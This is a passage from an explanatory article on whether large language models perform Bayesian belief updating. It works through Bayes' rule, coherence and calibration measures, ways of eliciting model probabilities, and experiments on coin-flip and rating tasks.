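# Can large language models perform Bayesian belief updating reliably?

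## What Bayes' rule requires and how a model's beliefs are measured

Bayesian belief updating means revising a probability in response to new evidence by the amount Bayes' rule prescribes. The rule goes back to a 1763 essay by Thomas Bayes and is now the usual standard for learning from evidence in statistics, much of philosophy and the theory of medical diagnosis. Large language models (LLMs), which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generate text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Developers do not program Bayes' rule into them, but people still ask them how likely a diagnosis or forecast is, then add facts and ask again. How useful the second answer is depends on how much the model changed its estimate.

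Experiments on whether LLMs follow Bayes' rule have given very different results, depending on the model, whether it could reason in writing or run code, and how researchers obtained its probabilities. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that LLMs generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered directly, but did far better when they could reason step by step and execute code. In this literature, a model's "belief" is the probability it assigns to a claim, as measured by a stated method. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025), a study of excessive agreement with users, explicitly uses this definition and assumes nothing about the model's internal workings.

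### The rule and a worked example

Suppose a disease affects 1% of people. A test comes back positive for 90% of those who have it (the test's sensitivity) and negative for 90% of those who do not (its specificity). Out of 10,000 people, 100 have the disease and 90 of them test positive, while 9,900 do not have it and 990 of them test positive. So 90 of the 1,080 people who test positive have the disease, and a person picked at random who tests positive has an 8.3% chance of being ill.

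Bayes' rule gives the same figure without the head count. Writing D for the disease and + for a positive result:

P(D given +) = P(+ given D) × P(D) / [P(+ given D) × P(D) + P(+ given no D) × P(no D)]

The 1% is the prior, or in medicine the pre-test probability, and the 8.3% is the posterior, or post-test probability. The rule has a second form that is easier to use, in which odds (the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation) take the place of probabilities:

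posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, here 0.90/0.10 = 9. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by this ratio gives posterior odds of 9 to 99, again a probability of 8.3%. Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues (2011) set out a similar problem both ways (2% prevalence, 96% sensitivity, 8% false positives) because the ratio form shows clearly that the base rate and the evidence must be multiplied. Taking the logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, turns this multiplication into addition, so −4.60 for the prior plus 2.20 for the test gives −2.40.

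If a second test with the same accuracy and independent errors also comes back positive, the odds rise by another factor of 9, to 81 to 99, and the probability rises to 45%. Counting the first result twice also gives 45%, but this is wrong because a copy of a result adds no evidence. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so a reasoner has to notice, for example, that the lab report in the referral letter and the one in the patient's file are the same report.

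Bayes' rule is an undisputed theorem about how the probabilities someone holds at one moment relate to each other. Using it to update beliefs also requires conditionalization, the principle that someone's new probability for a claim after learning some evidence should equal their old probability for the claim given that evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* treats conditionalization as one of the two core norms of the Bayesian view. The other is that a person's probabilities should obey the probability axioms at any given time.

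### Unequal weights on prior and evidence

Economists and psychologists have a convenient way of describing departures from the rule. They put a weight on each of its two terms:

posterior log-odds = a × prior log-odds + b × log likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule is the case a = b = 1. With a = 0 and b = 1, the reasoner ignores how rare the disease is and reports 90% after a positive test, which is complete base-rate neglect. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the reasoner under-updates, moving half as far as it should on the log-odds scale, and reports 2.9%. With a = 1 and b = 2, it over-updates as if it had counted the same test result twice, and reports 45%.

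Researchers estimate the weights by regression on many reported posteriors. In one experiment with human subjects, *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) estimated a weight of 0.681 on the prior and 2.196 on the evidence, meaning that people underweighted the prior and greatly overweighted the evidence. With those weights, the answer to the disease example would be about 84% instead of 8.3%. Both errors raise the estimate in that example, so a single wrong answer would not show how much each contributed. Separating them requires problems in which the prior and the strength of the evidence vary independently.

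### Why Bayes' rule is the standard, and what it leaves open

The best-known defence of the rule is an argument about bets. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if a claim is true, and a person considers its fair price to be $100 times the probability they give the claim. The *Bayesian Epistemology* entry gives the example of someone who assigns 75% to a claim and 30% to its negation. That person will pay $75 for a ticket on the claim and $30 for a ticket on its negation. Exactly one of the tickets will pay $100, so they lose $5 whether or not the claim is true. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

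David Lewis devised a version of this argument for updating, which Paul Teller first reported in 1973, and the disease test shows how it works. A bettor accepts all the figures above, which put the chance of a positive result at 10.8% and the chance of disease after a positive result at 8.3%. But the bettor's policy is to announce 90% after a positive result. Before the test, a bookmaker pays the bettor $8.33 for a ticket worth $100 if the patient is ill, and a negative result cancels this sale. The bookmaker also sells the bettor, for $8.82, a ticket that pays $81.67 if the result is positive. Both prices are fair by the bettor's own figures. If the result is negative, the first sale is cancelled and the bettor loses the $8.82 spent on the second ticket. If it is positive, the bettor collects $81.67 and then, at the new probability, pays $90 for a ticket on the disease that offsets the one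 already sold. The bettor again loses $8.82 overall.

How much this proves is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that the bookmaker can plan the trades only if the bettor has settled on the deviant policy in advance, and that a person can always decline to bet. The first point has less force against a language model, because an experimenter can learn the model's policy beforehand by running it on every possible test result. Some philosophers prefer a defence that doesn't involve money, which is that for any set of probabilities that breaks the axioms, another set obeys them and is closer to the truth however things turn out.

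The betting argument can also be used to measure how large a violation of Bayes' rule is. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates the largest share of a reasoner's wealth that a bookmaker can take through bets on the outcome, placed before and after the evidence, and bets on the evidence itself. The share is D/(1 + D), where D, for a yes-or-no question, is the gap between the present probability and the average of the probabilities the reasoner may move to. Under Bayes' rule that gap is zero, a condition known as the martingale property. A reasoner who neglects the base rate and moves to 90% after a positive result and 10% after a negative one has an average of 18.6% against a prior of 1%, and could lose up to 15% of their wealth. The under-updater with b = 0.5 could lose up to 0.4%.

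Bayes' rule does not specify where the prior should come from. Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that obeys the axioms, while objective Bayesians also require it to be unbiased, which roughly means spreading probability evenly unless there is reason not to. In the clinic, the prior depends on who is being tested. The 1% holds for a person picked at random, but a patient who has come in with symptoms may have a 20% chance of the disease before any test, and the same positive result then raises it to 69%. A model that answers 69% to a loosely worded question may therefore have updated correctly from a different prior than the questioner intended.

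### Two standards for a correct update

Researchers deal with this in two ways. One is to fix the prior and the likelihoods in the question and compute the reference posterior, the answer Bayes' rule gives for those inputs. Filbry and colleagues do this in one of their tests, arguing that a rational posterior is only well defined relative to a prior. When there are two possibilities, researchers can subtract the reference posterior from the model's answer. For more than two, they use the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. In the disease example, it is 1.83 if the model answers 90% and 0.03 if it answers 2.9%.

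The other standard is coherence, which means that the model's probabilities are consistent with one another. It can be checked without knowing the correct probabilities. Atwell and colleagues ask a model for its prior, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false, and its posterior. They then apply Bayes' rule to the first three numbers and compare the result with the posterior the model gave. This method can test how models update moral judgments or predictions about how a negotiation will end, where nobody can supply a correct likelihood ratio.

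A reasoner can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose one mistakenly believes that 10% of people have the disease, knows the medical test's accuracy, and reports a 50% chance of disease after a positive result. The update is correct, since 10% is odds of 1 to 9 and multiplying by 9 gives even odds, but the answer is six times the true figure of 8.3%. Suppose a second reasoner holds the same beliefs but reports 8.3%. This answer is right, but it doesn't follow from those beliefs. A model could easily do the same, since problems of this type are common in textbooks and on the web, along with their answers. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, point out that probabilities of 0.6 for heads and 0.4 for tails are coherent but wrong if the coin is fair. Probabilities that all match the true frequencies, however, must be coherent. The second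 reasoner passes the outside test only because it checked a single number.

The coherence test is also less informative when the stated likelihoods are extreme. In a replication of a psychological study, *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) asked GPT-4o and a Claude model how likely some evidence about air traffic control would be if a person was a pilot, and how likely if the person was a flight attendant. The models put the second likelihood at exactly zero in more than 90% of cases, compared with about a quarter of cases for human subjects. A zero makes the likelihood ratio infinite, and Bayes' rule then gives a posterior of 100% for any prior above zero. The models may have been rounding, but if so, the rounding makes any measured "error" in the posterior close to meaningless. The zeros also prevented a planned statistical comparison of the likelihood ratios.

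### Three ways to obtain a model's probability

Applying either standard requires numbers from the model, and there are three common ways to get them. The simplest is to ask the model directly. For instance, *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) asks the model after each answer how probable it is that the answer is correct, and requests only a number between 0 and 1 in reply.

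Another method is to read the probabilities that the model computes for its next token. The prompt asks whether a statement is true, and the researcher divides the probability of the token "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". If those are 0.60 and 0.20, with the remainder on other words, the measured belief is 0.75. For multiple-choice questions, the researcher does the same calculation with the letters A to D. This method requires access to token probabilities, which a commercial service may withhold.

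The third method is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in its output, and count the answers. If 7 answers in 10 are yes, the belief is 0.7. *BASIL* also tries a shortcut in which the model estimates how many times out of ten it would give a certain answer. This takes one question instead of ten, but it is a version of the first method.

If the answer is one token long and the model samples directly from its computed probabilities, the frequency of each answer over many runs will approach the probability read from the model. The two can differ when the model writes out its reasoning first. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) notes that the probability of the first token then does not measure the probability of the final answer. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same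 case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variance in the stated probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning, so a single probability stated by a reasoning model is only one sample from a distribution.

A more basic reason stated numbers and token probabilities can disagree is that a token probability measures how likely a particular string is to come next. When a correct answer can be worded in several ways, its probability is split among them. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that an answer's token probabilities accounted for only 4.9% of the variance in the model's stated confidence in it.

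Studies disagree on whether a model's stated confidence or the token probability of its answer is better calibrated, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) explains part of the disagreement. Kim and Kang tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning first, on four sets of questions. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability. The average probability was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. This change alone reversed which method looked better calibrated in 8 of the 20 pairings of model and question set. These models are small, but the shift also appeared in four larger ones of up to 72 billion parameters.

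That result complicates measuring updating by token probabilities. Giving a model new evidence changes the text before its answer, so some of the change in probability may be a response to the wording rather than the evidence. Replacing the evidence with an irrelevant sentence of similar length would show how much.

There is some reason to trust the probabilities that strong models state. Smolin and Wilder gave nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, 16 differently worded questions and decisions about kidney disease screening, a party game of hidden roles and the results of social science experiments. They checked how well a single underlying degree of belief predicted all the outputs. In the best models, the answer to one plain request for a probability captured over 90% of that predictive power, but in weak models it captured much less. This shows that the stated probability is informative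 about the model's other outputs, but not that it is correct.

### Calibration and three scores

Many studies score a model's probabilities against actual outcomes without examining how the model updates them. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so claims given 80% come true 80% of the time.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 for true and 0 for false. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

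To compute expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort predictions into groups of similar confidence, often ten groups of equal width. They find the gap between average confidence and actual frequency in each group, then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, and it depends only on the order of the scores. When the scores are a model's confidence in its own answers, the positive cases are the correct answers.

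The three scores rate the same reasoners very differently when applied to the whole population in the disease example, with each person tested once. ECE here groups people by the exact probability they received.

| Reasoner | After a positive | After a negative | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule (a = b = 1) | 8.3% | 0.1% | 0.0092 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Ignores the test (a = 1, b = 0) | 1% | 1% | 0.0099 | 0 | 0.50 |
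| Under-updates (a = 1, b = 0.5) | 2.9% | 0.3% | 0.0096 | 0.008 | 0.90 |
| Neglects the base rate (a = 0, b = 1) | 90% | 10% | 0.0900 | 0.176 | 0.90 |

The reasoner who ignores the test is perfectly calibrated. Base-rate neglect ruins calibration but doesn't change the ranking. Under-updating puts a patient's risk after a positive test at barely a third of its true value, yet it hardly affects the Brier score. It would affect ECE even less with the usual ten equal groups, because both of the under-updater's probabilities fall into the lowest group and the error drops to 0.004. Good scores on outcomes are therefore weak evidence that a model updates well, especially for rare conditions.

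### What "reliably" should mean

A reliable updater moves its probabilities by the right amount as well as in the right direction, but a popular measure in published results ignores the amount. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports the correlation between the change in a model's log-odds and the log likelihood ratio that the model itself assigns to the evidence. A model that always moved its log-odds exactly half as far as it should would still score a perfect 1.

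It also has to do so under varied conditions. Rewording a question without changing its content should not change the answer. The order of the evidence should not matter either, when the pieces are independent given the truth about the claim. Two positive tests and one negative leave the patient's probability at 8.3% in any order, because their contributions to the log-odds are added. Base rates also need to vary, because a test made up only of even-odds problems cannot detect base-rate neglect. At a prior of 50%, the prior log-odds are zero, so the weight a drops out of the equation and a reasoner who ignores base rates completely still gets every answer right.

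Long sequences are the hardest condition because each posterior becomes the next prior, so small errors compound. If a is 0.9 instead of 1, ten facts irrelevant to the disease, each with a likelihood ratio of 1, raise its probability from 1% to 17%, when it should stay at 1%. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found something similar when it tested Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, in repeated games. The model's early updates were about the size Bayes' rule required given its own probabilities, but its updates became too small as the games went on.

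## What theory says about next-word prediction and Bayesian inference

There is a mathematical reason to expect that training a language model to predict text will produce something like Bayes' rule. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the preceding text. Its penalty, called log loss or cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average penalty.

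Suppose that every document records tosses of a single coin. In half the documents the coin is fair, in the other half it lands heads 90% of the time, and nothing in the document identifies which coin was used. The best prediction for the first toss is 70% heads, the average of 50% and 90%. If it lands heads, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the biased coin from 50% to 64.3%, and the best prediction for the second toss becomes 0.643 × 90% + 0.357 × 50% = 75.7%. A model that predicted 90%, as if the coin were certainly biased, would have an average log loss of 0.92 bits on that toss, compared with 0.80 bits for a prediction of 75.7%. Training to minimise this loss therefore favours the Bayesian prediction, even though the data contain only tosses.

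When hidden tasks generate the data, the predictor with the lowest average log loss is the posterior predictive distribution. This is the average of the predictions for each hidden task, weighted by the task's posterior probability. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) gives a short proof of this general result.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used this idea to explain in-context learning, the ability of a model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without further training. Given that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, GPT-3 completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". In their account, biographies in the training text tend to move from name to nationality to occupation, so a model has to recognise this pattern, or "concept", to predict them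 well. The examples in the prompt raise the posterior probability of the same concept:

P(output given prompt) = sum over concepts of P(output given concept and prompt) × P(concept given prompt)

### Where the assumptions fail

Xie and colleagues proved that, as the number of examples grows, the model's most probable output becomes the correct one. The proof assumes that the model matches its training distribution exactly and that this distribution is a mixture of hidden Markov models. In a hidden Markov model, an unobserved state changes from step to step and determines the probabilities of the tokens. The proof also assumes that the task in the prompt generated some of the training data, and that each example carries enough information about the task to outweigh the unnatural transitions between examples, such as a jump from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi", which a real biography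 wouldn't contain.

A general-purpose chatbot meets none of these conditions exactly. No model fits its training text perfectly, and web text is not a mixture of hidden Markov models. A user can describe an invented disease with an invented prevalence, which may resemble little in the training data. In an experiment by Xie and colleagues, a small transformer trained on five artificial concepts could learn from examples of those concepts but not from examples of new ones. Developers also train chatbots further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. The argument about log loss doesn't cover this stage, because the training no longer aims to match the frequencies of text.

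Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem concerns only which answer the model rates most probable. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99% both satisfy the theorem, though at most one of them can have the right posterior.

A model also may not keep the prior implied by its training data. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) trained transformers on varying numbers of regression tasks. With up to about 64 tasks, a transformer closely matched the Bayesian estimator for those specific tasks and could not solve new ones. Above a threshold of roughly 2,900 tasks, it learned much like a model trained on unlimited tasks and could solve new ones, which required departing from the Bayesian estimator for its training tasks. This departure was useful, but it means that knowing the training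 data would not be enough to work out a model's effective prior.

### Transformers trained on a known prior

Most LLMs are transformers, neural networks whose attention mechanism lets each position in a text use information from other positions. Researchers can test whether transformers can perform Bayesian inference by training small ones on artificial data with a known prior.

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, repeatedly drew a function from a chosen prior, generated data points from it, hid some of the values and trained a transformer to predict them. They showed that the average loss equals the average KL divergence from the exact Bayesian prediction, plus a constant, so reducing one reduces the other. For a Gaussian process, a standard prior over curves, the network's predictions and confidence intervals were nearly identical to the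 exact ones.

Agarwal and colleagues tested a transformer with 2.67 million parameters on codes that match 20 symbols one-to-one with 20 outputs. The outputs not yet used are always equally likely for the next new symbol, so the correct probabilities are easy to calculate. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible codes, far too many to memorise. The transformer's uncertainty, which starts at 4.3 bits, was off by an average of 0.003 bits. Another transformer tracked a hidden state that changed over time. Its error was 0.000075 bits over 20 steps, the length used in training, and 0.029 bits over 50. A network of similar size without attention or memory had an error of about 0.4 bits at both lengths.

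These experiments show what the architecture can do. The researchers trained each network only on samples from the prior they later tested it on, and read its answer from its output probabilities. A chatbot, by contrast, has learned from text with no known prior, and its users ask for judgments in words.

Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, gave the same problem to a small purpose-trained transformer and five large language models. From a few input-output pairs, each model had to judge whether a one-to-one function on 16 numbers was arbitrary or self-inverse, meaning that applying it twice returns the original number. The purpose-trained transformer, with 2.8 million parameters, had an average error of 0.004 in the implied probability that the function was self-inverse. The error was 0.18 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with three other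 models from 2024 and 2025 in between. All five language models answered without reasoning, and the researchers estimated their probabilities from the top five tokens or from 20 samples.

The gap overstates the chatbots' weakness because the reference posterior depended on a prior they could not know. The researchers told them only that the function was one-to-one, not that half the functions were self-inverse.

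Purpose-built training also fails on some problems. In the same study, transformers with 2.8 million and 25 million parameters both failed to learn to recognise functions of the form ax + b in arithmetic modulo 17, with errors above 1 bit. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) found that transformers had more difficulty approximating Bayesian predictions as the number of dimensions and possible hidden tasks increased. The Bayesian predictor has the lowest possible loss, but training may not reach that loss.

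### Exchangeability and the martingale property

Researchers who don't know a model's prior can still test conditions that hold for every prior. One is exchangeability, which means that the probability of a set of observations doesn't depend on their order. In the coin example, heads then tails has a probability of 0.7 × 0.243 = 17%, and tails then heads has a probability of 0.3 × 0.567 = 17%. Conversely, a theorem by Bruno de Finetti shows that, under mild conditions, if a predictor's probabilities are exchangeable for an unlimited sequence, its predictions are those of a Bayesian with some prior over a hidden quantity, such as the coin's bias. Exchangeability is a reasonable assumption for patients in a randomised trial but not for the words of a sentence, whose order affects the meaning.

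Another is the martingale property from the previous section, which follows from the law of iterated expectations. For a claim C and evidence E that may or may not appear:

P(E) × P(C given E) + P(not E) × P(C given not E) = P(C and E) + P(C and not E) = P(C)

The probability that the coin is biased rises from 50% to 64.3% if the first toss is heads and falls to 16.7% if it is tails. Heads has a 70% chance and tails 30%, so the average probability after the toss is 0.7 × 64.3% + 0.3 × 16.7% = 50%, which is the prior. The toss is certain to change the belief, but the expected change is zero.

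A version for predictions also needs exchangeability. The possible predictions for the second toss after seeing the first, weighted by their probabilities, average to the current probability of heads on the second toss, by the law of iterated expectations. Exchangeability makes that equal to the current probability of heads on the first toss. Here the average is 0.7 × 75.7% + 0.3 × 56.7% = 70%, which matches the probability of heads on the first toss.

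Suppose a model predicts a 70% chance of heads on the first toss, and on the second toss 80% after heads and 60% after tails. Its average prediction for the second toss is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 60% = 74%. If the model generates the first toss itself and is then given it as input, its predicted chance of heads rises by an average of four percentage points, although it has received no information about the coin.

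A model can pass this test without updating well. For example, a model that predicted 70% after every sequence would pass but never learn anything. The Martingale Score, which measures whether a model's current belief predicts its next revision, relies on the same principle as this test.

### Violations in pretrained models

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4, all of which are now old. They gave each model a series of random values, had it continue the series many times without reasoning, and compared the continuations with those of a reference Bayesian model.

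After 50 coin tosses, most models satisfied the martingale property over continuations of 25 tosses, but GPT-4 was the main exception. Violations were more frequent over longer continuations of 100 tosses. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model in the main test except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated from it when the data were sentences about patients' symptoms and diseases. The uncertainty of Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 also shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's would as the number of observed tosses grew.

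Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They give the example of a company that is halfway through a 100-patient trial and asks a model to simulate the remaining patients. If the model violates exchangeability, its forecast can depend on whether it simulates patient 51 or patient 100 first. Failures over long continuations are weaker evidence for their conclusion because, as they acknowledge, small chances of error accumulate. A 1% chance per step becomes a 63% chance of at least one error over 100 steps. A model might therefore update well on data it is given but still be poor at generating long random sequences.

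In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that order affects predictions but argue that the important question is how much this reduces accuracy. They divide a model's average KL divergence from the Bayesian prediction into two parts: the divergence that remains after averaging its predictions over all orderings, and the extra divergence from using a single ordering. Suppose the right answer is 70% and a model gives 60% with the evidence in one order and 80% in the other. The averaged prediction is exactly right, but using only one order gives an expected divergence of 0.036 bits.

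Chlon and colleagues read next-token probabilities from Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, open models from 2024, after 256 random binary digits, adjusting the probabilities slightly to keep them above zero. With a single ordering of the digits, the divergence from the Bayesian prediction was 0.020 bits for the 7B model and 0.011 for the 14B. Averaging over orderings reduced this to 0.002 and 0.001 bits. With 256 digits, counting past frequencies gives almost the same prediction as Bayes' rule, so smaller samples are more informative. After four observations of a four-symbol sequence, the 7B model's averaged prediction was still 0.116 bits from the Bayesian one, though much closer to it than to the raw frequencies.

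Much of the order sensitivity comes from positional encoding, which marks each token's position in a transformer's input. When Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers without it, the effect of order disappeared to within numerical precision. Müller and colleagues had also left it out of their network to avoid order effects. The meaning of ordinary prompts depends on word order, so this remedy isn't available for chatbots.

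The effect of order varies widely across tasks and models. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, averaging over 16 orderings of the worked examples reduced the 7B model's loss by only 0.003 bits. When the model answered factual questions from passages of evidence, averaging reduced its loss by 0.15 bits per token, compared with 0.014 for Llama 3.1 8B. Averaging can't remove an error that every ordering shares. A doctor who enters a patient's findings once gets the prediction for that order, so a small average error over all orders is only limited reassurance.

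More recently, in *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B answer ordinary multiple-choice questions, each many times in a row and without reasoning, and recorded the token probabilities of the options at each step. A model's own earlier answers add no evidence about the question, so its probabilities should not drift on average. In Llama they drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the series with answers drawn separately from the model reduced the drift, as did training the model to make its early predictions match its later ones.

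A belief could settle and still be wrong or poorly calibrated. Llama answered 78% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly when asked directly, but only 50% when Kim and colleagues took its answer from the long series. Starting the series with five answers brought accuracy back to 78%, but calibration was worse, with an expected calibration error of 0.197 compared with 0.107 for the direct question.

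### What this implies for stated probabilities

The argument from log loss is about predicting how a text will continue, and a stated probability is part of the text. If most web pages about the disease test with 1% prevalence wrongly gave the answer as 90%, an ideal predictor of those pages would give "90%" a high probability. This would be correct Bayesian inference about what the page says, even though the 90% answer neglects the disease's base rate.

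A model's token probabilities can be more accurate than its written answers. On the self-inverse functions, Dalal and colleagues found that GPT-4o's most probable next token was correct 21.4% of the time, but its answer after step-by-step reasoning was correct only 9.0% of the time. Guessing would give 6.25%. They used a single prompt template, so the size of the difference may not generalise. Reasoning could also improve accuracy in principle, because a model that drifts when it generates coin tosses may still apply Bayes' rule correctly in writing or in code.

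*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that Bayesian inference is a useful benchmark even for a system that only roughly approximates it, because the deviations reveal something about the system. But we can't predict from either the optimality theorem or the martingale violations how far a stated probability will be from the correct one, and measuring that error requires problems with known answers.

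## Experiments where the correct probability is known

The most direct way to measure how a model updates is to choose a prior and a random process that generates evidence, run the process, and show the model the results. Bayes' rule then gives the correct posterior at every step.

Psychologists have used this design on people since the 1960s. Lawrence Phillips and Ward Edwards drew poker chips from one of two bags with different mixtures of colours, and asked people after each draw which bag the chips were coming from. If one bag is 70% red and the other 30% red, and each is equally likely at the start, drawing three red chips and one blue raises the probability of the mostly red bag from 50% to 84%.

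With a language model, the experiment measures different things depending on whether the prompt states the prior and whether the model can write out a calculation before it answers.

### Coin flips

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) studied the simplest case, a coin of unknown bias. They read token probabilities from open models of up to 12 billion parameters. These models are all now old, and they answered without reasoning.

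Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads. When the prompt stated what percentage of flips landed on heads, models trained only to predict text still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%, whatever the stated percentage was. Versions trained to follow instructions did somewhat better, mainly when the stated percentage was 0% or 100%.

Examples of flips worked better than the description. Just three flips brought Llama 3.1 8B much closer to the coin's true bias, but it still did not match that bias after 100. Larger models in the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, were no better at this than smaller ones.

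Gupta and colleagues also examined how models weigh old flips against new ones. They used sequences of 100 flips in which the chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. They fitted a formula that keeps a running count of heads and tails but multiplies the old counts by a discount factor before adding each new flip. A factor of 1 is ordinary Bayesian updating for a coin whose bias never changes. The best-fitting factor was 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.47 for its instruction-following version, and it ranged from 0.31 to 0.91 across the eight models tested.

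In a long sequence of coin flips, the latest flip's weight in a model's estimate is one minus the discount factor. This weight is 12% for Llama 3.1 8B and 53% for its instruction-following version. For a Bayesian who assumes the coin's bias is fixed and starts with all biases equally likely, the fiftieth flip has a weight of under 2%.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models' errors come mostly from poor priors, not faulty updating. The discount factors of some models make this hard to accept. A Bayesian who suspected that the coin's bias might change would also discount old flips, but a memory of about two flips is far too short for a coin whose bias changes once in 100 flips.

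Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, found the same pattern with a loaded die and with numbers drawn from a bell curve whose centre shifted halfway through. They tested two versions each of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B, again using token probabilities and no reasoning. All the fitted discount factors were below 1. The discounted formula described the models' predictions well, so Zhang and colleagues call the models proficient "discounted updaters". The mismatch between the formula and the predictions was typically less than 13% of the total error. Most of the remaining error was the gap between the formula and the true probabilities.

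In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) kept the coin's bias fixed for all 100 flips, so a changing coin could not explain the models' errors. They tested seven open models from the 2024 Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The models had to answer with a single letter, A or B. The researchers measured the probability each model gave to each letter, and swapped the letters' meanings to cancel any preference for one letter. The prompt included the running totals of heads and tails. With all biases equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads on the next flip is (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), so 15 heads in 20 flips give 16/22, or 73%.

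The models usually updated in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, and larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%. The error also depended on how the flips were divided into messages, which is irrelevant under Bayes' rule. For Qwen 2.5 3B, the average error was 26 percentage points when each flip came in its own message, 15 points when flips came in groups of ten and 18 points when they all came at once. Larger models were less sensitive to this.

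The larger models may have appeared to over-update because they were prompted to predict the next flip rather than to state a probability. If a coin has landed heads 75% of the time, the best single guess is always heads, so a model trained to give correct answers might put nearly all its probability on "heads" even if its estimate of the coin's chance of landing heads is lower. Asking the same models for a percentage would help to distinguish a best guess from an overestimate.

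### From a hidden quantity to a prediction

Samanta and colleagues used film ratings to test whether models can use an inferred hidden quantity to predict something else, as a doctor uses a diagnosis to predict how a patient will respond to treatment. They used real ratings to define four types of viewer, making up 12%, 18%, 28% and 42% of the population, and gave each model each type's average rating for 50 films. The model then saw one viewer's ratings, one film at a time, and had to infer the viewer's type and predict the rating of another film. The researchers replaced the films' titles and genres with anonymous labels so that the model could not rely on prior knowledge of cinema.

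The researchers compared the models' distributions with the reference posterior using total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move between options to make two distributions identical. Larger models were closer to the reference on the viewer's type but often further from it on the rating.

| Model | Distance on viewer type | Distance on predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
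| Llama 3B | 61% | 28% |
| Llama 8B | 62% | 40% |
| Llama 70B | 45% | 53% |
| Qwen 3B | 61% | 37% |
| Qwen 7B | 56% | 50% |
| Qwen 14B | 51% | 57% |
| Qwen 32B | 47% | 66% |

Some models predicted better when the prompt named the type they had rated most likely, but the gains were modest and uneven.

The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because they had less information than the reference. The reference used each type's full distribution of ratings, including for the film being predicted. The models received only average ratings, and the researchers left that film out of the profiles so that the models couldn't look up the answer. This missing information explains some of the distance from the reference, but not why larger models were further away. The larger models may have concentrated probability on the most likely rating, as they may have done with the coin.

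The benchmark also includes a medical task, which has no exact reference posterior. A simulated patient described symptoms over several messages, sometimes exaggerating or playing them down, and the model had to judge the patient's reporting style and the urgency of the case. The strongest models gave the correct style a probability of about 80% by the middle of the conversation, but the error in their urgency ratings stayed about the same as evidence came in. Even when the patient reported symptoms accurately, models rated 54% to 95% of the "urgent" cases as emergencies.

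### Betting tests across chats and within one

All the models in these experiments answered without reasoning. In an October 2026 study, Filbry and colleagues varied whether models could reason and whether they could run code. They first checked whether the models' stated probabilities were consistent enough to count as a probability distribution.

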